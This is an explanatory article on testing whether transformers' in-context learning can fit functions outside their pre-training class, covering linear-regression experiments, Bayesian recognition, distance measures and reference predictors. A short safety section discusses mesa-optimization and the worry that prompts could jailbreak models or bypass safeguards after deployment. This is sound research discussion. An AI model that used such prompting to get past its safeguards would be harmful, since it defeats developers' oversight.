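# Testing whether a language model can fit data from a function outside its pre-training function class

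## What the test asks and why the answer is disputed

In-context learning is a language model's improvement at a task when its prompt contains worked examples of that task. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold whatever the model retains from it, stay the same throughout. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the ability widely known in 2020, mostly through language tasks such as translation, but numbers show it just as well. Suppose a prompt reads:

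2 → 7, 5 → 13, 9 → 21, 4 →

A capable model will usually continue with 11. The rule behind the pairs, "double the input and add 3", does not appear in the prompt.

A model could arrive at 11 in at least two ways. It may have seen many straight-line rules in training, so it only has to work out from the three pairs which line this is. Or it may run some procedure that would fit a rule to the pairs even if its training had included no rules of that form. To distinguish these explanations, researchers give a model data from a kind of function that was absent from its training and check whether its predictions still improve as it gets more examples.

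A function class is a family of functions of one form, such as all straight lines, usually with a probability distribution over its members. The pre-training class is the function class, or mixture of classes, used to generate the model's training sequences. The query is the final input in the prompt (the 4 in the example above), and the model must predict its output.

A model trained only on straight lines can be tested in three ways that are easy to confuse. The first uses a new input, such as x = 4 on a line the model met in training, but never at that point. The second uses a new function, meaning a line that was not among the many in training. The third uses an out-of-class function such as y = x², which is not a straight line. Only the third case tests whether the model can fit a kind of mapping that its training did not supply.

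### A model that has seen only linear functions

It is hard to say which functions a large language model's training text contained. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) by training small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) from scratch, using only synthetic function data.

In their main experiment, each function has the form f(x) = w·x, where x is a list of 20 numbers and w is a list of 20 coefficients. The output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient. For every training sequence, the researchers drew a new w and new inputs from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions centred on zero, and arranged them as x1, f(x1), x2, f(x2) and so on. At each input, the model predicted the output from the pairs before it, and training adjusted the weights to reduce the squared error.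 Because the function changed with every sequence, memorizing any particular w would help little. The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. It trained for 500,000 steps on 64 sequences each, or 32 million functions in all.

Garg and colleagues say that a model in-context learns a function class up to an error ε if its loss at the query, averaged over random functions from the class and random inputs, is at most ε. This definition does not depend on how the model acquired the ability, so it applies equally to a class that made up the training data and to one that never appeared there.

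The trained model was then tested on new functions with newly drawn coefficients. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The baseline was least squares, the textbook method of choosing the coefficients that minimise the total squared error. With 20 unknown coefficients and no noise, 20 examples determine the function, so least squares makes no error. With fewer than 20, many linear functions fit the examples equally well. Least squares then chooses the one with the smallest coefficients overall, and the transformer's predictions were close to that function's.

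The model's success can't be explained by it storing its training functions and looking up the nearest one. The best match among all 32 million would leave an error of about 0.2, some three hundred times the model's error. A model trained on only 10,000 distinct coefficient lists did almost as well as the original, although the best of those lists would give an error of about 0.5. Averaging the outputs of nearby examples does not explain the result either. When the researchers fixed the pattern of plus and minus signs in the example inputs, so that the query almost always had a different pattern, the error after 40 examples was still only 0.004.

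So for new functions of a known class, the answer is a clear yes. The experiment doesn't test out-of-class functions, because every function in both training and the test was linear. A predictor that assumes linearity and only estimates 20 coefficients would do just as well. Least squares is such a predictor, and *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that one can view it as an "in-context learner" for linear models. But it can't fit a parabola. For example, the least-squares line for the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which lie on y = x², is roughly y = 4x − 3.3. At x = 5 that line gives 16.7, but the true value is 25. More examples would change the line's slope and intercept, but the fit would still be a straight line.

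Richer classes do not change this. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. After 100 examples of an unseen tree, its error was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program. Part of the gap reflects prior knowledge rather than better learning. Every question in these trees was whether an input was positive or negative, and when the researchers gave XGBoost just the signs, its error fell to 0.31. The transformer had learned regularities like this from millions of sample trees, and they might not help with other kinds of functions, or might even make its predictions worse.

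A bad score can also come from unfamiliar inputs rather than an unfamiliar function. When the researchers tripled the size of the inputs to the linear model, its error after 40 examples rose to 0.58, although the functions were still linear.

### Recognition and learning

The recognition account owes its best-known form to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Bayesian inference means updating the probabilities of a set of hypotheses as evidence comes in. In their model of a text corpus, a hidden "concept" governs the statistics of each document. Short biographies, for instance, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Predicting the next word well requires working out which concept lies behind the text so far, and a prompt full of examples triggers the same inference. After sentences giving Einstein's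 nationality and Gandhi's, the likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". In symbols:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The last factor selects the right concept. If the concepts are distinct enough, each further example shrinks the weight of the wrong ones relative to the right one, on average by a constant factor, until the right concept's term makes up nearly all of the sum. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions then become as accurate as possible, even though a string of unconnected examples looks quite unlike ordinary text. However, the proof assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the family that generated the training data. If it does not, the sum contains no right term to select. In their small simulation, in-context learning failed on prompts from unseen concepts.

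For functions, recognition means using the examples to select a known kind of function or to set its parameters. This implies that the error on any function outside the pre-training class has a lower bound that can be calculated.

The rival account, learning, starts from what a transformer can compute. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer with fixed weights can carry out a step of gradient descent on a linear model, changing the model's coefficients slightly in the direction that reduces its error. It can also carry out an update of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The linear model is held in the activations, the temporary values the network computes as it processes the prompt. On functions of eight inputs, trained transformers with eight or more layers agreed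 best with least squares, and those with two to four layers agreed best with ridge regression. One-layer transformers came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was loose. In a smaller version of the problem, the researchers could also read the least-squares coefficients out of the activations at around the twelfth layer.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a simpler construction. Set all coefficients to zero, take one gradient step on the squared error over N examples with step size η, and the prediction at the query is:

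(η / N) × sum over examples of y_i (x_i · x_query)

The formula adds up the example outputs, weighting each by the similarity between its input and the query. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the prompt, computes a sum of this form if its usual normalising step is removed. When the researchers trained a single layer of this kind on linear functions, its weights matched the construction. They conjectured that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but expected their results to explain "a limited part of a complex process". *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extended the hypothesis to next-token prediction, the kind of training that language models undergo.

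In a more recent argument of this kind, *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that a context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a small, structured change to some of the block's weights. But this holds for any context, including one that merely identifies a familiar task, so the result is not evidence for one account over the other.

Finding an algorithm inside the network also does not settle whether the network can fit out-of-class functions. A transformer could run gradient descent on a linear model correctly and still fail to fit a parabola, because the result is always a linear model. Von Oswald and colleagues got transformers to fit curved functions by adding layers that transform the inputs before the linear fit. However, training fixes those transformations, which limits the curves the transformer can fit.

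### Where the accounts overlap

Recognition and learning often lead to the same predictions for functions inside the pre-training class. Akyürek and colleagues varied the amount of noise in their linear data. The best possible Bayesian predictor for such data is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the coefficients. The transformer matched that predictor most closely at every noise level they tried. This behavior can be correctly described as either inference over known functions or running a regression algorithm.

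Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied this overlap systematically in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers on a fixed number of tasks and compared the results with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor considers only the tasks seen in training. The generalising predictor considers the whole distribution those tasks came from, which for linear functions again means ridge regression. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers, long training could push a model back towards memorising. Task diversity here means the number of training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies another kind of diversity, the share of the space of linear functions that the training tasks cover.

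Estimating 20 coefficients from data is learning in any ordinary sense, but it counts as recognition here because the model had already acquired the form of the function in training. Learning in the strict sense means using the examples to fit a mapping that doesn't belong to any kind of function from the model's training.

Other researchers define learning more loosely. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) define task recognition as identifying the task and applying prior knowledge, which a model can do even when the examples lack correct labels. They define task learning as capturing input-label mappings unseen in pre-training. They found both in three families of language models. Recognition did not improve with larger models or more examples, while task learning emerged with scale and grew with the number of examples. A new assignment of labels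 can still be a familiar kind of mapping, so their result does not establish learning in the strict sense. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the term even more loosely. It counts attention heads that favour Berlin over other capitals as the answer for Germany as task-learning heads, although that fact is surely in the training text.

Experiments on language models trained on real text have not settled the dispute. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argued that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but found that its ability to generalise to unseen tasks is limited in practice. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of open models with versions saved throughout training. The models could continue patterns of random tokens, which they can hardly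 have memorised, but did worse when the tokens were rare, which should make no difference to a purely symbolic procedure. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) gave 17 models prompts in which a nearby example conflicted with the overall rule. About a third tended to copy the example, and most of the others followed the rule. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the linear-function experiments because it tests Qwen-3 models on numerical functions.

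### The interest for AI safety

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) describe the same dispute as one between pattern-matching and learned optimization. In the pattern-matching view, in-context learning is a set of heuristics closely tied to the training data. In the other view, training has produced a network that runs an optimization algorithm with its own objective, which safety researchers call mesa-optimization. If in-context learning is only pattern-matching, a developer could in principle study the training data to predict what a prompt will elicit. A general fitting procedure would make that much harder, and Anwar and colleagues worry that in-context learning might enable dangerous new capabilities or bypass safeguards after deployment. They considered the evidence for learned optimization overwhelming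 on simple supervised tasks, but unclear for models trained on language. In the work on linear functions, the inner objective is just the squared error on the examples in the prompt, which is very different from a goal that conflicts with the developer's.

Their other concern is which behaviours a prompt can specify. If for any task there is a prompt that gets a model to perform it, then no safety training can fully prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof that a fairly small transformer can approximate any continuous function, given the right prompt. The proof relies on hand-crafted weights and unrealistically long prompts, and nobody knew whether ordinary training leads to anything similar. Researchers can use out-of-class functions to test which functions an ordinarily trained model can compute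 when given a prompt of practical length.

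## Choosing functions that lie outside the pre-training class

Most test functions are harder to classify than a parabola, which clearly lies outside a class of straight lines. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) recommends testing whether a model can learn genuinely new tasks from a prompt, and how this ability depends on the relationship between the new task and the training tasks. Researchers can describe that relationship quite precisely for numerical functions, and they need to do so before running the test because the choice of function largely determines what a good or bad score means.

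### Degrees of novelty

Suppose every training sequence came from a cosine wave, β cos(2πωx), with a random height β and a random frequency ω. Test functions for this model form a ladder:

1. A cosine whose exact height and frequency never came up in training.
2. A cosine whose frequency was possible in training but extremely rare.
3. A cosine from a band of frequencies that the researchers deliberately left out.
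4. A sum of two cosines, or a cosine of a cosine, when training showed only single ones.
5. A function of another form, such as a cubic or a staircase.

The newly drawn linear functions that Garg and colleagues used are on the bottom rung, and recognition is enough to explain success there.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) give the clearest example of testing with rare parameters in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They drew cosine frequencies from a distribution with an average of 1. The chance of a frequency below 0.01 or above 5 was less than one in ten million, so they expected about 100 such functions among the billion used in training. They tested the model on frequencies both inside and outside the range from 0.01 to 5.

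*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* shows how to leave a region of functions out of training. Its linear functions have 10 coefficients, scaled so that each list of coefficients is a point on a sphere. The training functions come from a cap around one fixed point. The cap's edge is between 15° and 180° from that point, and a 180° cap covers the whole sphere. Test functions come from bands 5° wide at a chosen angle. If a model can't go beyond the cap, the best it can do is use the nearest function inside it. For a test function θ degrees past the edge, this gives an error of 2 − 2 cos θ, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. So at 60° past the edge, the nearest training function is no better than answering zero. The paper also mentions an experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which the test coefficients were at right angles to those from training.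 Such test functions are uncorrelated with the training functions, so the training functions don't help to approximate them.

This method works well for linear functions because similar coefficients give similar functions. In other classes, excluding a range of parameters may not exclude any functions. For example, removing all negative frequencies from a set of cosines removes no functions, since cos(−ωx) equals cos(ωx). A milder form of this problem arose in the same paper when the 12 parameters of a small neural network were placed on a sphere. Networks near opposite poles resembled each other more than they resembled networks near the equator.

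To test functions further from the training class, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on straight lines and cosines and tested it on weighted sums of the two. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested other functional forms. These were square roots, cubics, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and networks built from a different kind of unit. How far a function lies outside the training class depends on the training data as well as the function's formula. The sum of a linear and a quadratic function is a new form for a model trained only on linear functions, but a combination of training classes for a model trained on both.

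### Three meanings of "outside"

Researchers who call a function "outside the pre-training class" can mean at least three things: it had zero probability in training, no member of the class equals it, or no member closely approximates it.

Zero probability is the weakest of these criteria. If coefficients come from a continuous distribution, every individual line has probability zero, including the lines drawn during pre-training. A whole family of functions can also have zero probability and still belong to the class. For example, Yadlowsky and colleagues used sparse linear functions, in which only 2 of the 20 coefficients are nonzero. These functions are still linear, although a random draw of 20 Gaussian coefficients has zero probability of producing one.

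The same thing can happen less visibly with neural networks. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on random two-layer networks with 20 inputs and 100 hidden units. Each hidden unit was a ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They then tested the transformer on linear functions, which it had never seen. Its error was 0.34 after 20 examples, 0.05 after 50 and 0.01 after 100. However, the pre-training class includes linear functions, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z and two hidden units can therefore reproduce any linear function exactly. Garg and colleagues also fitted a two-layer network directly to the same examples by gradient descent, with similar errors of 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003. The transformer may have been fitting a ReLU network, as it had in training.

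No member of the pre-training class equals an out-of-class function, but some member may come very close to it. The function y = 2x + 3 + 0.001 sin x is not a straight line, yet a model that can fit only straight lines will predict it almost perfectly. Flexible classes can closely approximate many functions that they do not contain. With one input and an adjustable threshold for each unit, a ReLU network with 100 hidden units can produce a graph with about 100 bends, which is enough to follow y = x² between −1 and 1 to within about 0.0001. The networks in Garg and colleagues' experiment, however, had no thresholds, so doubling all the inputs doubles the output, and no such network can follow a parabola across a wide range of input sizes.

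A function class can also be defined by approximation. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, study the class of all functions within a distance δ of some polynomial of degree d with bounded coefficients. They cite the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, by which a polynomial of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval arbitrarily closely. If a pre-training class contained polynomials of every degree, no continuous function on such an interval would be far outside it.

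A test can distinguish recognition from learning only if every function in the pre-training class approximates the test function poorly. Recognition then predicts that the error will level off at the best in-class error, however many examples the prompt contains, while learning allows it to keep falling. If some function in the class approximates the test function well, both predict a low error, so a low error doesn't support one over the other.

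### Measuring the distance

A simple measure of distance is the share of the test function's variance that the best member of the class leaves unexplained:

R = min over g in F of E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var f(x)

Here f is the test function, F is the pre-training class, and E is an average over the test inputs. The numerator is the best in-class error. R is 0 if some member of F reproduces f, and 1 if the best member does no better than always predicting f's average. R can exceed 1 when F contains no constant functions, as with linear functions that have no intercept. For straight lines with an intercept, R is one minus the R-squared that regression software reports.

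For one simple kind of model, the numerator is provably a floor. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* analyses a single attention layer, without the usual normalising step, trained on linear functions. When such a model receives examples of some other function, its expected squared error is:

error of the best linear predictor + a term that shrinks like 1/M + a term that shrinks like 1/N²

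M is the number of examples in the test prompt, and N is the number in each training prompt. Adding examples to the test prompt removes only the middle term. The result assumes that the test inputs follow the same Gaussian distribution as the training inputs, and it doesn't cover transformers with many layers.

R depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the class is all straight lines and the inputs are spread evenly over a range. For y = sin x, R is about 0.0001 between −0.5 and 0.5, where the sine is nearly straight. It rises to 0.002 between −1 and 1, and to 0.39 over a full wave, from −π to π. The position of the range matters as well as its width. For the parabola y = x², R is 1 between −1 and 1, where the best line is flat, but only about 0.00015 between 10 and 11. So a reader who learns that a model was trained on lines and tested on a parabola can tell little about the test's difficulty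 without also knowing the inputs. If a researcher widens the test range to make R larger, the training inputs need to cover the wider range too, because unfamiliar inputs can spoil predictions even for familiar functions.

Calculating R can reveal that a test function is closer to the pre-training class than it looks. Wang and colleagues used cubic functions of the form w·x³, where each of the 20 inputs is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution and cubed separately. The best linear function explains 60% of the variance of these functions, so R is 0.4. A model could therefore beat the trivial answer by a wide margin using only a linear fit. R is also not symmetric. A sparse linear function is at distance zero from the class of all linear functions, but most linear functions are far from the sparse class.

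Researchers also have to decide how to treat parameters that are very rare in training. In theory, Yadlowsky and colleagues' training distribution allows every positive frequency, so R is 0 for any cosine, which is misleading for frequencies the model never saw in practice. It makes more sense to let F contain only frequencies that appeared reasonably often, say up to 5. With standard Gaussian inputs, R is then about 0.33 for a cosine of frequency 5.1 and practically 1 for one of frequency 6. The cutoff is a judgement call, and a researcher should report it.

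For linear classes, an ordinary regression on a large sample of inputs gives the minimum distance between the function and the class. For neural networks, one has to search for the closest member, and if the search misses it, the function will look farther from the class than it is.

### Sources of test functions

Researchers can adjust R by testing weighted sums of functions from the pre-training class. R is 0 when one function has all the weight, and it rises as the weights become more equal. Since the model can already fit each function separately, a failure must have to do with combining them. But if two functions are uncorrelated and the class includes every scalar multiple of each, R can't exceed 0.5, because the best single member always explains at least half of the variance. Sums can also produce false positives, because a Bayesian predictor that is uncertain whether the function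 is a line or a cosine averages their predictions, and that average is itself a weighted sum. This effect should fade as more examples reduce the uncertainty, so a good fit after many examples is better evidence than one after a few.

Using extreme parameter values keeps the functional form fixed and changes only how often such functions appeared in training. However, extreme functions are often harder to fit regardless of the training data. For example, a fast oscillation may rise and fall several times between two neighbouring examples, and then no method could recover it without knowing the form in advance.

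Other basis functions offer a more systematic way to leave the class. A basis is a fixed set of simple functions, and each test function is a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x) + … + a_wφ_w(x)

Hsu and colleagues use powers of x and splines, which are polynomial pieces joined together. Once the basis is known, least squares can fit the weights, so it is easy to check that the examples contain enough information. A researcher could train a model on polynomials up to degree 3 and then add higher powers one at a time. Wang and colleagues' square-root functions need care because their formula takes the root of Gaussian inputs, half of which are negative. Anyone reusing it has to decide how to handle the negative inputs.

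Gaussian processes produce functions with no short formula. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated, given the distance between the inputs. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* compares the squared exponential kernel, whose functions are smooth everywhere, with the Matérn ½ kernel, whose functions are jagged everywhere. The inputs lie between 0 and 29. For inputs one unit apart, the correlation between outputs is about 0.94 in the study's smoothest setting and about 0.37 in its roughest.

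A function drawn this way will almost never belong to a class with a fixed number of parameters, but it can be close to a function that does. Over a short range, for example, a smooth function looks much like a low-degree polynomial. A jagged function is less like familiar forms, but only the examples near the query help much in predicting its value there, so it is harder to tell whether the model is fitting the function or just averaging nearby outputs. In this study, the noise had the same variance as the functions, so even a perfect predictor would leave half of the variation in the outputs unexplained.

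Random neural networks are often closer to linear than they seem. For ReLU networks like those of Garg and colleagues, the best linear function with an intercept leaves only about 27% of the variance unexplained on average, so these networks are useful mainly when a researcher can measure the nonlinear remainder separately. They also make poor test functions for a model trained on similar networks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the ReLU-trained model did best on all four test functions, including the networks with S-shaped (sigmoid) units, and a ReLU network fitted by gradient descent performed about equally well. We would expect this if the ReLU class simply approximates all four functions better than the linear and quadratic classes do.

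A random lookup table gives each input an output drawn independently of all the others. It is a poor test function, even though it is far from almost any class of ordinary functions, because the outputs in the prompt give no information about the output at a new input. The best possible prediction is the average output, and its expected squared error equals the table's variance however many examples the prompt contains. A perfect learner and a model that can only recognize familiar functions would both fail, so the test can't distinguish them.

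If the query repeats an earlier input, the model can succeed, but only by copying the earlier label. Wang and colleagues built a task like this, with five possible inputs and a new pairing of inputs with labels in each sequence. After 20 examples, the chance that the query has already appeared is about 99%. Models trained on a wider range of labels handled unseen labels better, but they had learned to find the earlier occurrence and repeat what followed it, which doesn't involve fitting a function.

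So a good test function needs a regularity that connects the examples to the query and that the pre-training class does not already supply. But a model can only pick up regularities that its own tendencies favour, such as smoothness, and someone who thinks the model only recognises functions from pre-training could always redraw the class afterwards to include whatever the model got right. Writing down F and calculating R before the test prevents this redrawing, at least for models whose training data are known.

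### Tasks and problems

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, use a different vocabulary for some of these distinctions. They call a function class a "task" and a set of function classes a "problem". (In the experiments with caps on a sphere, a "task" is a single function.) They then define three levels of generalization:

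- Intra-task generalization: the model trains on some functions from a class and is tested on others from the same class.
- Intra-problem generalization: the model trains on several base classes and a few combinations of them, and the test uses other combinations of the same kind.
- Inter-problem generalization: the model trains on the base classes alone, and the test uses combinations.

Zhang and colleagues used four base classes, sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x, each multiplied by a random number. They combined these by adding two functions, multiplying them, or feeding the output of one into the other. In the addition experiment, one model trained on the four base classes plus sums of sin x and sin 2x. A comparison model trained on the same base classes plus sin 3x in place of the sums, so that both models saw the same number of classes. Testing on sin x + cos 2x measures intra-problem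 generalization in the first model, which has seen other sums, and inter-problem generalization in the comparison model, which has seen none. The researchers found strong intra-problem generalization but little inter-problem generalization.

Intra-task generalization corresponds to the bottom rung of the ladder, and inter-problem generalization corresponds to the rung for sums and compositions. Intra-problem generalization is between them, because the model has already seen the operation applied to other functions. In these experiments, none of the three levels requires a basis that is absent from training.

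A combination of base functions can easily end up back inside the pre-training class. For example, sin x · cos x = ½ sin 2x, so the product of two base functions would belong to a third base class. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by adding constants to the base functions, though their main purpose was to keep the functions from approximating one another. They shifted the functions of x down by 0.5 and those of 2x up by 1, which gives the product extra terms that no single base function has. They chose sines and cosines because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated. This is exactly true for inputs spread evenly over a full period, but their inputs came from a clipped bell curve, under which cos x and cos 2x are still somewhat correlated.

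## Reference predictors and scores

Suppose a transformer has seen only straight lines and cosine waves in training, and a researcher tests it on a sum of the two:

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.5 cos(2πx)

The inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution, and after many examples the model's mean squared error settles at 0.125. The outputs of f have a variance of about 0.375, so the model leaves a third of the variance unexplained. The best straight line would also leave a third unexplained on the same data, so the model may have done no more than fit a line.

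### From a constant to an informed fit

The simplest reference predictor ignores the query and always gives the average output, so its error equals the variance of the function. The linear part contributes 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 to this variance and the cosine part contributes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Because the parts are uncorrelated, the total is 0.375. Dividing each error by 0.375 puts it on the same scale as R. A model whose predictions are far off can score well above 1.

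A slightly better method copies the output of the nearest example. If that example is a distance r from the query, the expected squared error for f is about 0.25r² + 0.25(1 − cos 2πr), which is 71% of the variance at r = 0.25 and 13% at r = 0.1. Copying therefore beats the best straight line once the prompt has an example within about 0.16 of most queries. An error below one third of the variance shows that a model has fitted the wave only if it is also below the nearest-neighbour error.

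Another reference is the best predictor within the pre-training class. The best line is 0.5x, which misses the cosine part and leaves an error of 0.125, or one third of the variance. The best cosine is 0.5 cos(2πx), which leaves two thirds. The two-thirds figure assumes cosines with no horizontal shift, like those Yadlowsky and colleagues use. If shifts were allowed, the cosine class could imitate the line with a very tall, very slow wave, which is almost straight near zero, and its best error would also drop to about a third.

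A general method assumes little about the form of the function. Gaussian-process regression, for example, assumes only that nearby inputs have similar outputs, to a degree set by the kernel. Its prediction is:

prediction = k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

Here y lists the example outputs, K holds the kernel's value for each pair of examples, k* holds its value for the query and each example, and s² is the noise variance. The result is a weighted sum of the example outputs. Examples close to the query usually get more weight, and examples close to each other share weight. This method needs several examples per wave to follow f, and 95% of the inputs fall in a range about four waves wide, so it would take a few dozen examples to do well. If a model's error falls at a similar rate, the model could be doing some general kind of smoothing.

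The last reference is an informed fit, which uses the true form a·x + b·cos(2πx) and estimates only a and b. Two noiseless examples are almost always enough to reduce the error to zero. The comparison is unfair to the model, but it shows whether the prompt contains enough information. If the informed fit also does badly, we can't tell from the model's failure whether it can learn.

The right reference predictors depend on the function class. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses least squares for linear functions, and nearest neighbours and tree-fitting programs for decision trees. For random neural networks, its reference is a network of the same design trained on the examples in each prompt.

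A poorly chosen reference predictor can make an ordinary result look remarkable. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on linear functions of 20 inputs in which only 3 coefficients were nonzero. After 10 examples its error was 0.09, slightly above the 0.08 reached by the Lasso, a standard regression method that favours coefficients of exactly zero. The transformer would look much better if compared only with plain least squares, which should leave at least half the variance unexplained at that point.

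### The error that recognition predicts

For numerical functions, the Bayesian sum over concepts becomes a sum over the functions g from training. Under squared error, the best prediction at a query x is the average of their outputs, weighted by their probabilities, as Akyürek and colleagues explain:

prediction(x) = sum over g of p(g | examples) × g(x)

A function's weight depends on how common it was in training and how well it fits the examples. If the model assumes Gaussian noise with variance s² in the outputs, then:

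p(g | examples) is proportional to p(g) × exp(−(total squared error of g on the examples) / 2s²)

The average weights each function g by its prior probability p(g) multiplied by how well g fits the examples. The function f was not in the training data, so p(f) is zero, and f gets zero weight however many examples it fits.

As examples accumulate, the weight shifts towards the training functions with the lowest error. The best line has a mean squared error of 0.125 and the best cosine has 0.25. If the two have equal prior probability and s² = 0.25, each new example multiplies the cosine's weight, relative to the line's, by a typical factor of e^(−0.125/0.5), or about 0.78. After 20 examples the cosine has less than 1% of the line's weight, so the prediction is almost the same as the line's and the error levels off at one third of the variance.

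The same argument works for any finite list of functions with a single best member. Each function's total squared error grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the gap between the best function and any other keeps widening, and the exponential shrinks the other function's weight towards zero. The error therefore levels off at the best in-class error. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for mixtures of clusters of linear functions. In their formula, the examples change each cluster's weight and move its centre. If one cluster fits the examples better than another, its relative weight rises, even when the examples come from a function of a different form. A cluster also gains weight if its training inputs resembled those in the prompt.

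The plateau depends on several conditions:

- The examples and the query must come from the same input distribution, because the best line for one range of inputs may be poor for another.
- In a continuous class, every individual function has prior probability zero, so the argument has to be about neighbourhoods. The prior must give some probability to functions close to the best member, and none to functions close to f.
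- The assumed noise must be above zero. If the model is certain that outputs are exact, every line and cosine is ruled out after a few examples, and Bayes' rule gives no prediction at all. One can treat noiseless training as the limit of very small noise, in which the prediction approaches the class member with the lowest squared error on the examples.
- There should be a single best member. With a tie, the prediction may remain a mixture of several functions.

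Mixtures matter because an average of class members can be outside the class. With two thirds of the weight on the best line and one third on the best cosine, the error is 22% of the variance, below the supposed floor of 33%. The function f is exactly the equal average of y = x and y = cos(2πx), although neither fits the data well enough to keep much weight. So for lines and cosines, the plateau is a prediction only about long prompts. For all linear functions of a given set of inputs, it is also a lower bound for short prompts, because an average of linear functions is itself linear.

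Unlike an impossible function, a rare one can catch up with the best line given enough examples. Suppose f appeared in the training data a million times less often than the best line. With s² = 0.25 as before, each example shifts the log odds towards f by about 0.25. The initial disadvantage is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so f would catch up after roughly 55 examples. A curve that stays flat up to 40 examples and then drops would therefore still be consistent with recognition.

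If the class is dense, meaning that its members can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely (as polynomials of every degree can), the best in-class error is zero and there is no plateau. If the prior also gives some probability to every neighbourhood of f, the Bayesian error can keep falling as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on how much prior probability lies near f. Recognition and learning would then both produce a falling curve, and the test can compare only how fast the error falls.

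### Fits from a limited number of examples

The best in-class error applies with unlimited examples, but real prompts are short. Yadlowsky and colleagues gave their models prompts with 16 examples of a linear function of 20 variables. Without noise, 16 examples fix the coefficients along 16 of the 20 directions and give no information about the other 4. If the coefficients come from the same Gaussian distribution in every direction, each direction accounts for a twentieth of the variance on average. The lowest possible expected error is therefore 1 − 16/20 = 0.2 of the variance, even though the class contains the exact function.

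An error of 0.2 is therefore the lowest possible for these functions, but a poor result for linear functions with only 2 nonzero coefficients. The 20 inputs form 190 pairs, and after 3 noiseless examples only the correct pair will fit exactly, barring rare coincidences. An informed fit that tries all 190 pairs would make no error from then on.

When the test function lies outside the class, a short prompt causes a further problem. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out the exact expected error of least squares when the output depends partly on variables that the fit leaves out. Let σ² be the variance that the best linear function leaves unexplained, d the number of inputs and n the number of examples. For n of at least d + 2:

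expected error = σ² × (1 + d / (n − d − 1))

The formula assumes independent standard Gaussian inputs, and that the unexplained part behaves like Gaussian noise unrelated to those inputs. Belkin and colleagues also give a formula for fewer examples than inputs. If S is the variance that the best linear function does explain, then for n up to d − 2:

expected error = S × (1 − n/d) + σ² × (1 + n / (d − n − 1))

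With S = 0 and σ² = 1, for instance, any fit at all makes matters worse than answering zero. With no unexplained part, the formula reduces to the 1 − n/d of the noiseless example. For a test function with 20 inputs of which the best linear function explains 60%, the two formulas give:

| Examples in the prompt | Expected error, as a share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 2.65 |
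| 18 | 7.66 |
| 19 to 21 | infinite |
| 22 | 8.40 |
| 30 | 1.29 |
| 40 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| unlimited | 0.40 |

The peak occurs where the number of examples is close to the number of input variables. There are then just enough examples to determine the coefficients, so the fitted function matches every output exactly, including the part that no linear function can explain. This may require very large coefficients, which make predictions at other points very inaccurate. The infinite values are averages over all possible prompts. The error on any one prompt is finite, but a few prompts give errors so large that the average does not converge as more prompts are sampled, so a researcher measuring the peak should also report the median.

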